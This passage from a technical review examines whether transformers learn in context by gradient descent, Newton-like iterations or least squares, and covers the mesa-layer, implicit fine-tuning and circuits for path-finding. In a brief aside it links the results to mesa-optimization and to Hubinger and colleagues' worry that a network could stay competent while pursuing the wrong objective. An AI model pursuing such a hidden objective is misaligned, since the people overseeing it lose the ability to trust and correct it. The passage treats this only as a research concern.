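where $\gamma$ is a small constant. This shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most. Suppose $S$ has the values 1 and 1/16 in two independent directions, and $\gamma = 1/2$. The transformation multiplies the inputs by 0.5 in the first direction and by about 0.97 in the second, so the ratio between the two curvatures falls from 16 to about 4. Later gradient steps can then make progress in both directions at once. This is a form of preconditioning, and it adapts to the examples in the input, which the preconditioner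 of a single trained layer cannot do.

A network that applied one layer twice agreed almost perfectly with two steps of GD++. So did a five-layer network with separate weights in each layer, after the researchers tuned a step size and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in all. But this time averaging the network's weights with the construction raised the loss, so only the network's behaviour supports the claim about five layers. The match was also weaker with softmax attention and LayerNorm, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size.

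In all these tests, each token held both an input and its target. When inputs and targets were in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched the loss of only one gradient step. Just before its loss fell to that level during training, the first layer's output began to depend on the neighbouring token. Apparently the first layer had learned to join each input to its target, leaving the second layer to take the gradient step.

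### Networks trained to predict a sequence

Solving a set of regression problems almost requires a learning algorithm. In later work, von Oswald and colleagues instead trained networks only to predict the next vector in a sequence. The simplest task was the one behind Propositions 1 and 2, with a new hidden matrix for every sequence. In harder versions, the network saw only part of the underlying state, or the vectors passed through a nonlinear function. Memorising a single matrix doesn't help with any of these tasks, so training still rewards a network for inferring the rule from context.

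A single linear layer again learned one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer linear network, the relevant matrix products split into blocks, each close to zero or to a multiple of the identity matrix. The researchers replaced each block with its average value, which cut the description of every head from 3,200 numbers to 16 with almost no change in performance. Averaging the compressed weights with the original ones also barely hurt performance. Yet the researchers found the compressed formula hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm, so they still needed indirect evidence about what the network was doing. They also could not connect the formula exactly to Proposition 2, the construction that preconditions the query before taking a gradient step.

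They got that evidence from two probes. The first was used to decode the next vector, which the network has to predict, from the activations at each layer. It became more accurate with depth and longer context, as expected if every layer takes another step towards the answer. But any network that refines its prediction gradually would give the same result. The second probe was used to decode the preconditioned query $z$ that the early layers compute in Proposition 2, and it also improved with depth and context. This is stronger evidence, because a network that was not solving something like least squares would probably not need to compute $z$. Neither probe can show that later layers use the decoded information. The researchers concluded that the network lowers the loss and improves the conditioning of the problem at the same time. Its error was close to that of six steps of Proposition 2,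 and they had chosen the settings of those steps for accuracy, not resemblance to the network.

Full transformers, with softmax attention, MLPs and LayerNorm, gave similar results. The input now had one vector per token. After training, a probe could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the first layer's output, as the constructions predict, but not vectors from further back. When the input contained only part of the state, the first layer gathered several recent vectors, which a least-squares solution requires in that case.

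The constructions use linear attention, so the researchers checked whether softmax mattered. They trained a linear attention layer to reproduce the outputs of one softmax layer in a trained transformer, then swapped it in. When the vectors had enough dimensions, replacing a layer from the second onwards hardly changed the loss. The swap failed in the first layer, where copying depends on sharp attention to a single position. The result in later layers counts against a rival explanation, that the network predicts by induction head, looking up the most similar earlier vector and copying what came next, because that lookup needs sharp attention in the later layer too. The lookup also gets much less accurate as the number of dimensions grows, whereas least squares does not if the context grows in proportion.

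The best evidence that these transformers learned a method related to least squares may be an error that both make. After training on sequences, the transformers were given regression problems in a new format, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on. Their predictions got worse at first, then improved with more examples. The first layer had learned to pair every vector with the one before it, so it also paired $y_1$ with $x_2$, which are unrelated. An ordinary least-squares program given the same overlapping pairs shows the same early rise in error, and an unrelated method would be unlikely to share such a specific mistake. Tuning a separator token while keeping the network's weights fixed helped considerably.

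### The mesa-layer

If transformers spend many layers approximating least squares, a layer that solves it exactly should save them the trouble. von Oswald and colleagues designed one and called it the mesa-layer. At each position $t$, a head computes

$$\hat{\Phi}_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t'=1}^{t} \lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'} \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert \Phi \rVert^2$$

and adds $\hat{\Phi}_t q_t$, multiplied by the usual projection matrix, to the residual stream. The keys $k$ serve as the inputs of a regression problem, the values $v$ as its targets and the query $q$ as the test input. The layer updates the exact solution as each token arrives, using a standard method called recursive least squares. A stack of linear attention layers would need unlimited depth to do the same.

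A network with one softmax layer and one mesa-layer beat every other model in the study, including seven-layer transformers. Ordinary transformers approached its performance as they got deeper, which the researchers took as further support for their account. This support seems weak, because least squares is close to the best possible method for these tasks. Any network that gets better at them will approach the performance of a network with least squares built in, whatever it does internally.

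A mesa-layer runs an optimization algorithm during the forward pass, and it represents an objective more explicitly than anything researchers have found in an ordinary transformer. But it is not an example of learned optimization, because its designers built the minimization and the form of the objective into the architecture. Training only determines which keys, values and queries go into it. TreeQN's tree search is similarly built in.

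### A rival account: Newton's method

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, argued that ordinary transformers improve far too quickly from layer to layer to be running gradient descent. The method they propose instead is an iterative version of Newton's method, which builds up an approximate inverse $M$ of the matrix $S$ and uses it to estimate the rule:

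$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k \sum_i x_i y_i .$$

The speed is easiest to see with one input variable, where $S$ and $M$ are just numbers. The relative error of the estimate is then $1 - SM_k$, and a line of algebra shows that every iteration squares it:

$$1 - SM_{k+1} = (1 - SM_k)^2 .$$

Gradient descent with a fixed step size instead multiplies the error by a constant at each step. If both methods start with a relative error of 1/2 and gradient descent halves its error each time, their errors shrink as follows.

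| Steps | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1/256 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 1/65,536 |

Gradient descent and Newton's method end at the same answer, but their rates of convergence can distinguish them. Gradient descent takes 15 steps to match four Newton iterations and about a thousand to match ten. The number of gradient steps needed to match a transformer layer should therefore grow in proportion to depth if each layer does a fixed amount of gradient descent, and exponentially if each layer does a fixed number of Newton iterations.

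Fu and colleagues trained a 12-layer softmax transformer the same way Garg and colleagues did, then froze it and fitted a new linear readout to each layer to get that layer's prediction. For each layer, they looked for the number of Newton iterations, and separately of gradient steps, that gave the most similar errors. Between layers 3 and 9, each layer matched about three more Newton iterations than the one before. The matching number of gradient steps grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps. The last few layers had essentially reached the least-squares solution.

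A second experiment used inputs with a condition number of 100, which slows gradient descent badly. The directions of high and low variance changed with every input, so no fixed preconditioner could help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 Newton iterations, the same number as with well-conditioned inputs.

These results rule out one plain gradient step per layer, but they fit more than one alternative. Fu and colleagues found that BFGS, another fast method that uses curvature, matched the transformer in the same way, so they claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also note later work showing that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method. GD++ partly does this, because it changes the inputs again at every layer and its corrections build on one another. Much of the disagreement is now about what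 to call an algorithm that takes gradient steps while repeatedly correcting for curvature.

How a layer does this is still unclear. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can run $k$ Newton iterations in $k + 8$ layers, but 12 layers would allow only four iterations, far fewer than the 21 that the trained network matched. Their construction also replaces softmax with a simpler function. For both reasons, it cannot describe the trained network.

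A transformer might also reach the least-squares answer without iterating. With one input variable, the least-squares weight is $\sum_i x_i y_i / \sum_i x_i^2$. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), this gives 10/5 = 2 in a single division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a transformer with linear self-attention that approximates such a formula directly. Accurate final answers are therefore weak evidence of iteration, and the main evidence is the steady improvement between layers.

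### Outside the training range

Doubling every target $y_i$ while leaving the inputs alone is an easy test for all the methods considered so far, because least squares, Newton's method and gradient descent from zero all double their predictions. Rescaling the inputs is a less decisive test, because gradient descent with a fixed step size would also do badly on it.

In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer on noiseless regression and then made the targets ten times larger. Its squared error rose by a factor of $10^8$, compared with a factor of 100 for any method that scales properly. Shallow networks improved faster per layer than gradient descent does per step, as Fu and colleagues had reported, but going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference. The error levelled off near $10^{-8}$,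 about a million times higher than gradient descent eventually reaches.

Liu and colleagues attribute the plateau partly to multiplication, which gradient descent needs at every step. They proved that a single softmax attention layer cannot exactly square a number for all inputs, and an eight-layer transformer that they trained to multiply was still imprecise. They also trained networks with linear attention or gated convolutions explicitly to reproduce gradient steps. Applying these networks repeatedly reduced the error to about $10^{-13}$. A network can therefore represent gradient descent very precisely, but a standard transformer trained only to give good answers did not learn to. Near-perfect precision is a harsh standard for a learned algorithm, and I think the failure under scaling matters more than the plateau.

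Naim, Bolte and Asher (2026), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, found an equally abrupt failure with polynomials of degree 1 to 6. They drew the coefficients from between −1 and 1 in training and from wider ranges at test time, keeping the inputs the same. The examples still determined each polynomial, so least squares stayed exact. For straight lines, the transformer's mean squared error rose from 0.000009 to 0.04 when the range doubled and to 27 when it grew tenfold. Always answering zero would give an error of about 44 at the tenfold range.

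Garg and colleagues described their network as degrading gracefully, and it did on several tests. For example, it performed well when the query came from a different region of space than the examples. Their scaling results were more mixed.

| Change at test time | Original scale | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues: larger rule weights | 0.0006 | 0.0016 | 0.0278 |
| Garg and colleagues: larger inputs | 0.0006 | 0.043 | 0.58 |
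| Naim and colleagues: wider range of coefficients | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 |

The two studies measure error on different scales, so only the growth along each row is comparable. In Garg and colleagues' study, tripling the rule's weights, which triples the targets, raised the error about 46-fold. In Naim and colleagues' later study, tripling the range of coefficients raised it almost 70,000-fold, although the networks had the same number of layers and heads. Part of the difference may come from the training data. Garg and colleagues drew weights from a normal distribution, which occasionally produces large values, whereas Naim and colleagues never trained their network on a coefficient above 1. Their network also started with a much smaller error, so the same increase would be a larger multiple.

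Naim and colleagues trained a network without the final normalisation, and it failed in much the same way. Transformers usually normalise the final vector before reading out a prediction, which limits how large the prediction can be and could stop a network from outputting a correct answer it had computed internally. But when they multiplied all the targets in a prompt by a constant, the predictions of the network without this normalisation still grew more slowly than the targets. Attention narrowed to the equivalent of about two tokens when the query was far outside the training range, but flattening the attention did not fix the problem. Longer training and wider training ranges changed the size of the errors without removing the pattern.

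Some evidence also suggests that different transformers do not all use the same algorithm. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites 2024 work on adversarial attacks, which alter an input to cause a large error. Attacks on one regression transformer transferred poorly to classical algorithms, and even to transformers that differed only in their random starting point. If they all ran the same procedure, an attack on one should usually work on the others.

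### How the variety of training tasks changes what a network learns

The experiments so far mostly gave the network a fresh rule for every input. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, instead drew every training problem from a fixed list of $M$ rules, with eight input variables and some noise in the targets. They compared the trained network with two ideal methods. One is ridge regression, which is optimal for new rules. The other knows the list and assumes that the answer is on it. It weights each rule $w^{(i)}$ by how well it fits the examples,

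$$p_i \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - w^{(i)\top} x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, and predicts with the weighted average of the rules. This is the Bayesian answer for someone who believes that the training rules are the only ones.

When trained on up to about 64 rules, the network behaved like the method that is given the list of training rules, and it did badly on new rules. As the list grew, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,000 and 33,000 rules, more training data brought the network closer to the method that is given the list. Above the threshold, more data from the same list brought it closer to ridge regression, even though this meant doing slightly worse on the training rules than it could have. More layers or wider vectors raised the threshold, so larger networks needed more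 training rules before they generalised.

The method that memorises looks more like a search than ridge regression does, because it scores each candidate on a definite list, although it then averages the candidates instead of picking the best one. But Raventós and colleagues compared only predictions, so their results do not show that the network stores the list or computes the scores.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats the network's behaviour as a mixture of these two strategies. The weight on each depends on how well it has predicted the training data so far and how complicated it is. Storing a long list of tasks is complicated, so the general strategy has an advantage early in training. The memorising strategy predicts the training data better, and with enough training this can outweigh its complexity. This account explains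 why some networks learn to handle new tasks and later lose the ability. It also predicts that the time until this loss grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks, which the paper's experiments confirmed.

With only three fitted numbers, the mixture predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, in regression, classification and a task of estimating proportions. Because it doesn't use the networks' weights, it cannot identify the mechanism that produces those outputs. A network whose predictions match ridge regression might compute them by gradient steps, Newton's method or a direct formula. The Bayesian account is therefore compatible with the iterative ones, which describe how the network computes the function that the Bayesian account identifies.

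In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) traced the mechanisms transformers use for one simple kind of task. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences generated by a fixed list of random processes. Each process had ten possible states, and the probability of each next state depended only on the current one. They ablated the connections between the transformers' components one at a time and found separate circuits for generalising and memorising.

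The generalising circuit is a form of induction head that averages what came after every earlier occurrence of the current state. If state A has led to B three times and to C once, the network predicts B with probability of roughly three quarters. The memorising circuit pools information from the whole sequence into a summary of which process produced it, and later layers use this summary to recall that process's probabilities. The network memorised when it was trained on few processes, and generalised and kept doing so when it was trained on many. At intermediate numbers, the generalising circuit formed first and the memorising circuit eventually replaced it. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower boundary of this intermediate range to which circuit forms faster during training, and the upper boundary to a limit on how many processes the network can encode.

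Neither circuit takes gradient steps or improves an answer over several rounds. The generalising circuit counts, which is close to optimal for this task. So gradient descent cannot be the general explanation of in-context learning, even in small transformers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, similarly concludes that transformers run algorithms on their context, but that the training distribution shapes which ones.

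### A solver with a limited range

A standard transformer trained on varied enough regression tasks most plausibly learns an approximate, iterative least-squares solver that works for roughly the range of numbers it saw in training. This is not a general algorithm, because least squares does not depend on units, and a network that does much worse when the targets are in centimetres instead of metres is not fully carrying it out. But the network seems to have learned more than a loose collection of memorised responses, which would not handle millions of new rules, converge at the rate of a second-order method, or make the same pairing mistake as a least-squares program.

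Networks made only of linear attention are a cleaner case, since a single trained layer has very nearly the weights that implement a step of gradient descent. They come closest to justifying the claim by von Oswald and colleagues to have found a concrete toy model of mesa-optimization, though they model the algorithm more than the danger. Hubinger and colleagues worried about a network that stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong objective. In new situations, the standard transformers that researchers have tested on regression lose competence first.

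## Whether large language models learn from examples by gradient descent

The networks in the regression experiments trained almost entirely on inferring rules from examples. Language models train on ordinary text, and their ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt is a by-product. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) claimed in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that this ability is also gradient descent, and that a language model implicitly fine-tunes itself on the examples in its prompt. Fine-tuning is further training that uses gradient descent to adjust a finished model's weights for a new task. If they were right, every large language model would be running an optimization algorithm that nobody had designed into it.

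### Reading attention as a weight update

The argument starts from the same match between gradient descent and linear attention as the hand-built layer. Take a linear layer with initial weights $W_0$, and let $x_i$ be its input on training example $i$ and $e_i$ the error signal at its output, multiplied by minus the step size. After training, its output on a new input $x$ is

$$(W_0 + \Delta W)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x_i^\top x) .$$

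The sum on the right is linear attention with the errors as values. Dai and colleagues call this the dual form, and they apply it in reverse. They take an attention head in a language model, leave out the softmax, and separate the tokens $x'_i$ that belong to the examples from the rest of the prompt. The head's output is then

$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top\Big)\,q ,$$

where $q$ is the attention query and $W_0$ now stands for what the head would do without any examples. The sum looks like a weight update, so they call the values $W_V x'_i$ "meta-gradients".

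In a layer that gradient descent has trained, the $e_i$ come from a loss and vanish once the layer gives the right answers, but the values in a language model are whatever $W_V$ produces. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed $W_V$ so that the values would be the errors of a linear model, but the dual form doesn't show that pretraining does the same. A linear attention head with random weights fits the second formula equally well, so the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on experiments.

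### Comparing prompting with fine-tuning

Dai and colleagues ran their experiments on two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text-classification datasets. They put up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on the same examples in a single pass, one at a time in prompt order, and changed only the matrices that produce keys and values. They compared the two procedures in four ways.

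| What they compared | 1.3B model | 2.7B model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the mistakes corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 86% | 89% | none |
| Direction of the change in attention outputs (cosine similarity) | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention weights within the query text (cosine similarity) | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
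| Ranking of the example tokens by attention (rank correlation) | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random weights |

The high percentages in the top row are weaker evidence of similarity than they appear. On one sentiment dataset, the smaller model was right 70.5 percent of the time with no examples, 73.9 percent after fine-tuning and 92.7 percent with examples in the prompt. Any method that corrects most of a model's mistakes will also correct most of the few that fine-tuning corrects, whatever the method's mechanism. The two procedures are also supposed to be alike, yet their accuracies differ by 18.8 percentage points.

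Random changes are also a weak baseline, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions has almost no similarity to any other given direction. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) used untrained models as the baseline instead. A transformer with random weights has not acquired in-context learning, so any similarity it shows cannot come from a learned algorithm. For the change in attention outputs, similarity averaged about 0.09 over five datasets for both the trained 1.3B model and the untrained one. It averaged 0.12 for a model with trained token embeddings and normalisation layers but otherwise random weights. Most of the similarity on this measure apparently comes from the architecture and from feeding both procedures the same text.

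These scores are lower than the original ones because Deutch and colleagues also corrected the measure. Dai and colleagues had rescaled every output vector to length one before taking differences, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is $z$, and two procedures add unrelated random vectors $r$ and $r'$, each $\sqrt{3}$ times as long as $z$. In a high-dimensional space, all three vectors are nearly perpendicular, so both results are about twice as long as $z$. After rescaling, the two differences point along $r - z$ and $r' - z$. They share the component $-z$, which gives them a cosine similarity of about 1/4. Without the rescaling, the average for the trained model over all six datasets falls from 0.187 to 0.102.

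The trained model did score somewhat higher on how its attention weights changed, averaging 0.22 against 0.15 for the untrained one, though most of that gap came from a single dataset. Dai and colleagues also drew support from an analogy with momentum, a running average of past gradients that many optimizers use. They added a running average of past values to the attention layers of a new model, and its average in-context accuracy rose from 51.9 to 54.7 percent. But the running average also gives recent tokens more weight, which earlier work had found helpful, so the improvement can be explained without gradients.

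### What a layer can know

Fine-tuning also needs information that a forward pass cannot supply. The gradient for the weights in layer 5 measures how changing them would affect the final error, which depends on every layer above. During a forward pass, layer 5 receives nothing from those layers. A transformer therefore cannot fine-tune itself in the way Dai and colleagues describe, with each layer applying its own share of the true gradient as the prompt passes through.

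Deutch and colleagues call this constraint layer causality and tried a form of gradient descent that satisfies it. They used the model's output matrix to convert each layer's output directly into a next-token prediction, then updated that layer to reduce the prediction's loss. No gradient passed between layers. This raised the average similarity to in-context learning from 0.102 to 0.167 for attention outputs, and from 0.267 to 0.336 for changes in attention weights. The scores are still low, and the gain might come from the modified procedure's much larger updates.

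Layer causality does not count against the kind of gradient descent that von Oswald and colleagues studied, in which one attention layer can compute the gradient of a small linear model. Dai and colleagues instead refer to the gradient of the whole transformer with respect to its own weights. The regression experiments therefore offer little support for the claim that language models fine-tune themselves. Even if that claim is false, a language model might still optimize some simpler model inside its activations.

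### Possible weights and pretrained weights

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the literature conflates two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning gradient descent. The second is that pretraining on natural text produces such weights for any well-defined task. Researchers have proved the first claim by constructing such weights, and they have kept adding constructions. For example, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, consider prompts that list a model's earlier attempts with their scores. They show that suitably chosen attention weights imitate REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

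Shen and colleagues argue that experiments on small transformers trained on regression don't show that large language models learn from examples by gradient descent either. Under what they call the in-context objective, these small transformers train on lists of examples, each followed by a query, from the same family of tasks used to test them. A language model sees few such lists in training and has to handle tasks it wasn't specifically trained on.

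They also compared the hand-built weights with those of LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023 that represents each token with 4,096 numbers. If the inputs and targets each had that size, the construction's key and query matrices would have 8,192 rows and columns, with 4,096 ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. More than 99.99 percent of their entries would be zero, as would about 75 percent of the entries in the value matrix. LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries close to zero.

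This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. The zeros appear because von Oswald and colleagues put inputs and targets in separate slots of the token. If one rotated the coordinates of the residual stream and adjusted the matrices to match, the network would compute exactly the same function with hardly any zeros. Shen and colleagues also ask how a model could know the factor $1/N$ in the construction, since the number of examples varies between prompts. The question is fair for linear attention, but softmax attention takes an average, which supplies roughly this factor automatically.

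### The order of the examples

Their main argument relies on the model's outputs rather than its weights. An algorithm counts as equivalent to in-context learning if running it on the examples and then showing the updated model only the query always gives the same output as showing the original model the examples followed by the query. If the examples are reordered, both outputs must change by the same amount. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each update, so their order does not affect its result. Language models' answers do depend on the order of the examples, often strongly. In-context learning is therefore not equivalent to full-batch gradient descent, whether gradient descent updates the whole model or some part of it.

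The proof is valid, but it excludes much more than gradient descent. Exact least squares also ignores the order of the examples, as does Bayesian inference that treats them as independent draws. Order sensitivity is evidence that language models don't exactly follow any of these methods, but it is little help in determining which one the models approximate.

Sensitivity to the order of the examples also does not rule out gradient descent that takes them one at a time. Take a model $\hat{y} = wx$ with $w = 0$, a step size of 0.2, and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(wx - y)^2$ on each example. Let the examples be $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 2)$, which no single $w$ fits. If $(1, 2)$ comes first, $w$ moves to 0.4 and then to 0.88. In the opposite order, it moves to 0.8 and then to 1.04. One step on the summed loss gives 1.2 in either order. Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned their models one example at a time in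 prompt order, so order sensitivity does not count against their claim, as Deutch and colleagues point out. Even a network built to take full-batch steps can be sensitive to order if it has several layers and a causal mask, because the early examples cannot attend to the later ones.

Shen and colleagues considered sequential methods and tested them. They gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from AG News, a dataset of news articles sorted by topic, in ten different orders and measured how much its output probabilities varied. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples in the same orders, using full-batch gradient descent, stochastic gradient descent (which updates on a few examples at a time) and Adam, a variant with adaptive step sizes. In-context learning was much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning with any of the three methods. The results were similar for two other language models,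 Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

However, the researchers fine-tuned for up to 200 passes over the eight examples and measured sensitivity to example order every 20 passes. They report that sensitivity fell as training went on, as expected when an optimizer settles near a solution. Dai and colleagues compared in-context learning with a single pass of fine-tuning, where order should matter most. The measurements make it unlikely that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning to convergence, but they don't test the single-pass version.

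Shen and colleagues tested the equivalence more directly and also found evidence against it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on one to eight examples and compared its ten most probable next tokens with those it produced when the examples were in the prompt. The two lists overlapped less than lists from two prompts that gave the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight AG News examples gave 42 percent accuracy, and it took 512 examples to reach 69 percent. They suggest that the model uses the prompt to recognise a task and then applies what it has already learned about that task, and that fine-tuning on a few examples does not achieve this. *IA2* (2025) similarly found that prompting and fine-tuning produce different internal activations even when the outputs look alike.

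They also looked for a smaller model inside the transformer by fine-tuning only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, and found similar gaps. They acknowledge that this covers a tiny fraction of the possibilities. An inner model might not correspond to any single matrix, and its loss might be unrelated to next-token prediction.

### Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

Another line of work seems to restore the link between prompts and weight updates, this time with an exact equation and ordinary softmax attention. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider one transformer block, an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for a token on its own, and $a_C$ the output when the token follows a context $C$. The block with the context computes $W a_C$ and passes it on. The block without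 the context would compute the same thing if its first matrix were $W + \Delta W$, with

$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^\top}{\lVert a \rVert^2} ,$$

because $a^\top a = \lVert a \rVert^2$, and so $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a_C - a) = W a_C$. In one dimension, if $W = 5$, $a = 2$ and $a_C = 3$, the context changes the result from 10 to 15. Raising the weight to 7.5 and leaving out the context also gives 15. In general, $\Delta W$ is a matrix of rank one, a column vector times a row vector, and it is the smallest change to $W$ that matches the context's effect in this way.

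The equation above leaves out the residual stream, which also carries the attention output past the MLP. Dherin and colleagues account for this by changing the MLP's bias, a constant vector added at the end. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to every token position and to blocks with layer normalisation, and checked it on transformers trained on regression. Modern language models such as Llama and Gemma have no such bias, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, instead change the MLP's output matrix in Llama blocks and a vector that scales the MLP's output in Gemma blocks. Applying the changes layer by layer reproduces the whole network.

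Researchers tested whether changes to the weights of Gemma 3 1B could replace a prompt, which asked for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of an irritated robot. They removed the prompt, recomputed the changed weights for every new token, and compared the output with the original model's output when given the prompt. In 32-bit arithmetic, the two models chose the same token every time. In a less precise 16-bit format, they agreed on 87.5 percent of tokens, and on all of them after a correction for numerical stability. The changed weights are calculated from an ordinary run with the full prompt, so the match confirms the algebra but yields no new prediction about the model.

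The equation requires only that $a$ is not zero. It holds for random weights, for prompts that contain no examples, and for recurrent networks in place of attention. Because even a model that learns nothing from its prompt satisfies the equation, the equation alone cannot be evidence that training produced a learning algorithm. The comparison with untrained models undermined the similarity scores for much the same reason. Goldwaser and colleagues say that rewriting the context as a change of weights does not imply that the transformer runs this learning procedure, and they note that infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output.

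Dherin and colleagues go further and describe the changes as gradient descent. As the model takes in more tokens, the matching weights form a sequence $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$, and each step is a gradient step of size $h$ on the loss

$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^\top W) .$$

But as they acknowledge, this works for any sequence of additive updates. The loss is defined from the step it is supposed to explain, so a random walk would also count as gradient descent. This is a little like the bottle cap in the 2019 paper, where one can always write down a behavioural objective but it explains nothing about the cap. The result also differs from fine-tuning because every query token needs its own $\Delta W$, whereas fine-tuning leaves one set of weights for all later questions.

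The identity can still be used to ask questions whose answers differ between networks, such as whether the weight changes reduce the error on the task and whether a single change works for many queries. In a transformer trained on linear regression, Dherin and colleagues found that the changes lowered the test error about as fast as fine-tuning the MLP did, and in a similar direction. In a one-layer network, a single change fitted to 100 queries was a good approximation for new ones. Both findings are limited to networks trained on regression.

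### Tests on language models in 2026

Direct tests mostly suggest that language models learn from examples by a mixture of mechanisms. In *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-7B labelled examples similar to each test item. They gave the same examples to two simple classifiers, a logistic regression trained by gradient descent and a vote among the nearest examples. The language models agreed slightly more often with the vote. However, the two methods can overlap, since a trained softmax layer's gradient step can itself be a vote weighted by nearness, as the work on small classifiers showed. When the examples were less relevant, the language models stopped resembling either classifier and did better than both, probably by relying on what they had learned in pretraining. With ten examples on one sentiment dataset, the two classifiers scored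 72 and 73 percent, while the language models scored at least 90.

*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) intervened on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while the model learned the structure of a graph from its context. The results fitted neither pure lookup, as in induction heads, nor pure Bayesian inference about the structure. The paper favors the explanation that both processes run in parallel and the residual stream combines them before the model makes its prediction.

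*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026) comes closest to a causal test of learning from errors. After reading "I gave a book to her", people and language models are more likely to use that construction again instead of the one in "I gave her a book". The effect is stronger when the first sentence uses a construction that is unusual for its verb. Zhou and colleagues argued in 2025 that this pattern points to an error-driven update, since a gradient step is also larger when the error is larger.

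To look for that update, they recorded activations from Llama models that had read such sentences, averaged them into a vector, and added the vector to the activations of a model that had read none. This reproduced the basic effect from the middle layers onwards. Changing the part of the vector that encodes the verb's usual preference changed the model's choices as predicted. The vectors also contained an error signal, a record of how unexpected the sentence was, and editing it shifted the model's choices much as a gradient update would. But the unedited vectors did not make surprising sentences more influential, so the model was apparently not using the signal. An averaged vector may leave out part of what happens when a model reads the sentence, so the error-driven update could lie elsewhere. To find gradient descent in a language model, researchers would have to identify the quantity it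 adjusts and the error it reduces, and then show that changing either one changes the answer.

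## Search in transformers trained to find paths through trees and graphs

It is hard to recognise the algorithm a language model uses to learn from its prompt, because nobody knows in advance what that algorithm should be. Path-finding is easier to study. The input describes a graph, a set of nodes connected by one-way links called edges, and the network has to find a path from a start node to a goal node. The textbook algorithms for this task produce different intermediate results. Breadth-first search finds every node one step from the start, then every node two steps away, and so on. Depth-first search follows one branch to a dead end, then backs up and tries another. Backward chaining starts at the goal, finds the node that leads to it, then the node that leads to that one. Researchers can compare a trained network with each algorithm, and can control how many steps ahead the network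 has to look.

### Climbing from the goal

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, trained a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer to find paths in binary trees of 16 nodes, where every node has at most two children and every node except the root has exactly one parent. The input lists the edges, then the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), then the root. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. After training on 150,000 trees, a tiny fraction of the possible ones, it got the whole path right for 99.7 percent of new trees.

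The hard part is choosing at a fork, because nothing near the root shows which child leads to the goal. One example is a small tree with the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 2→5, 3→6 and 5→7, where the root is 1 and the goal is 7. The first layer adds a copy of each edge's first node at the position of its second node, so that one position holds the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the input. Each later head finds the edge that ends in the node just reached and copies that edge's first node to the last position, so in this tree the heads move back from 7 to 5 and then to 2. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. They work like induction heads in reverse, retrieving what came before a match instead of after it.

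| Layer | What the head copies to the last position | Chain so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, the goal | 7 |
| 2 | 5, from the edge 5→7 | 5→7 |
| 3 | 2, from the edge 2→5 | 2→5→7 |
| 4 | 1, from the edge 1→2 | 1→2→5→7 |

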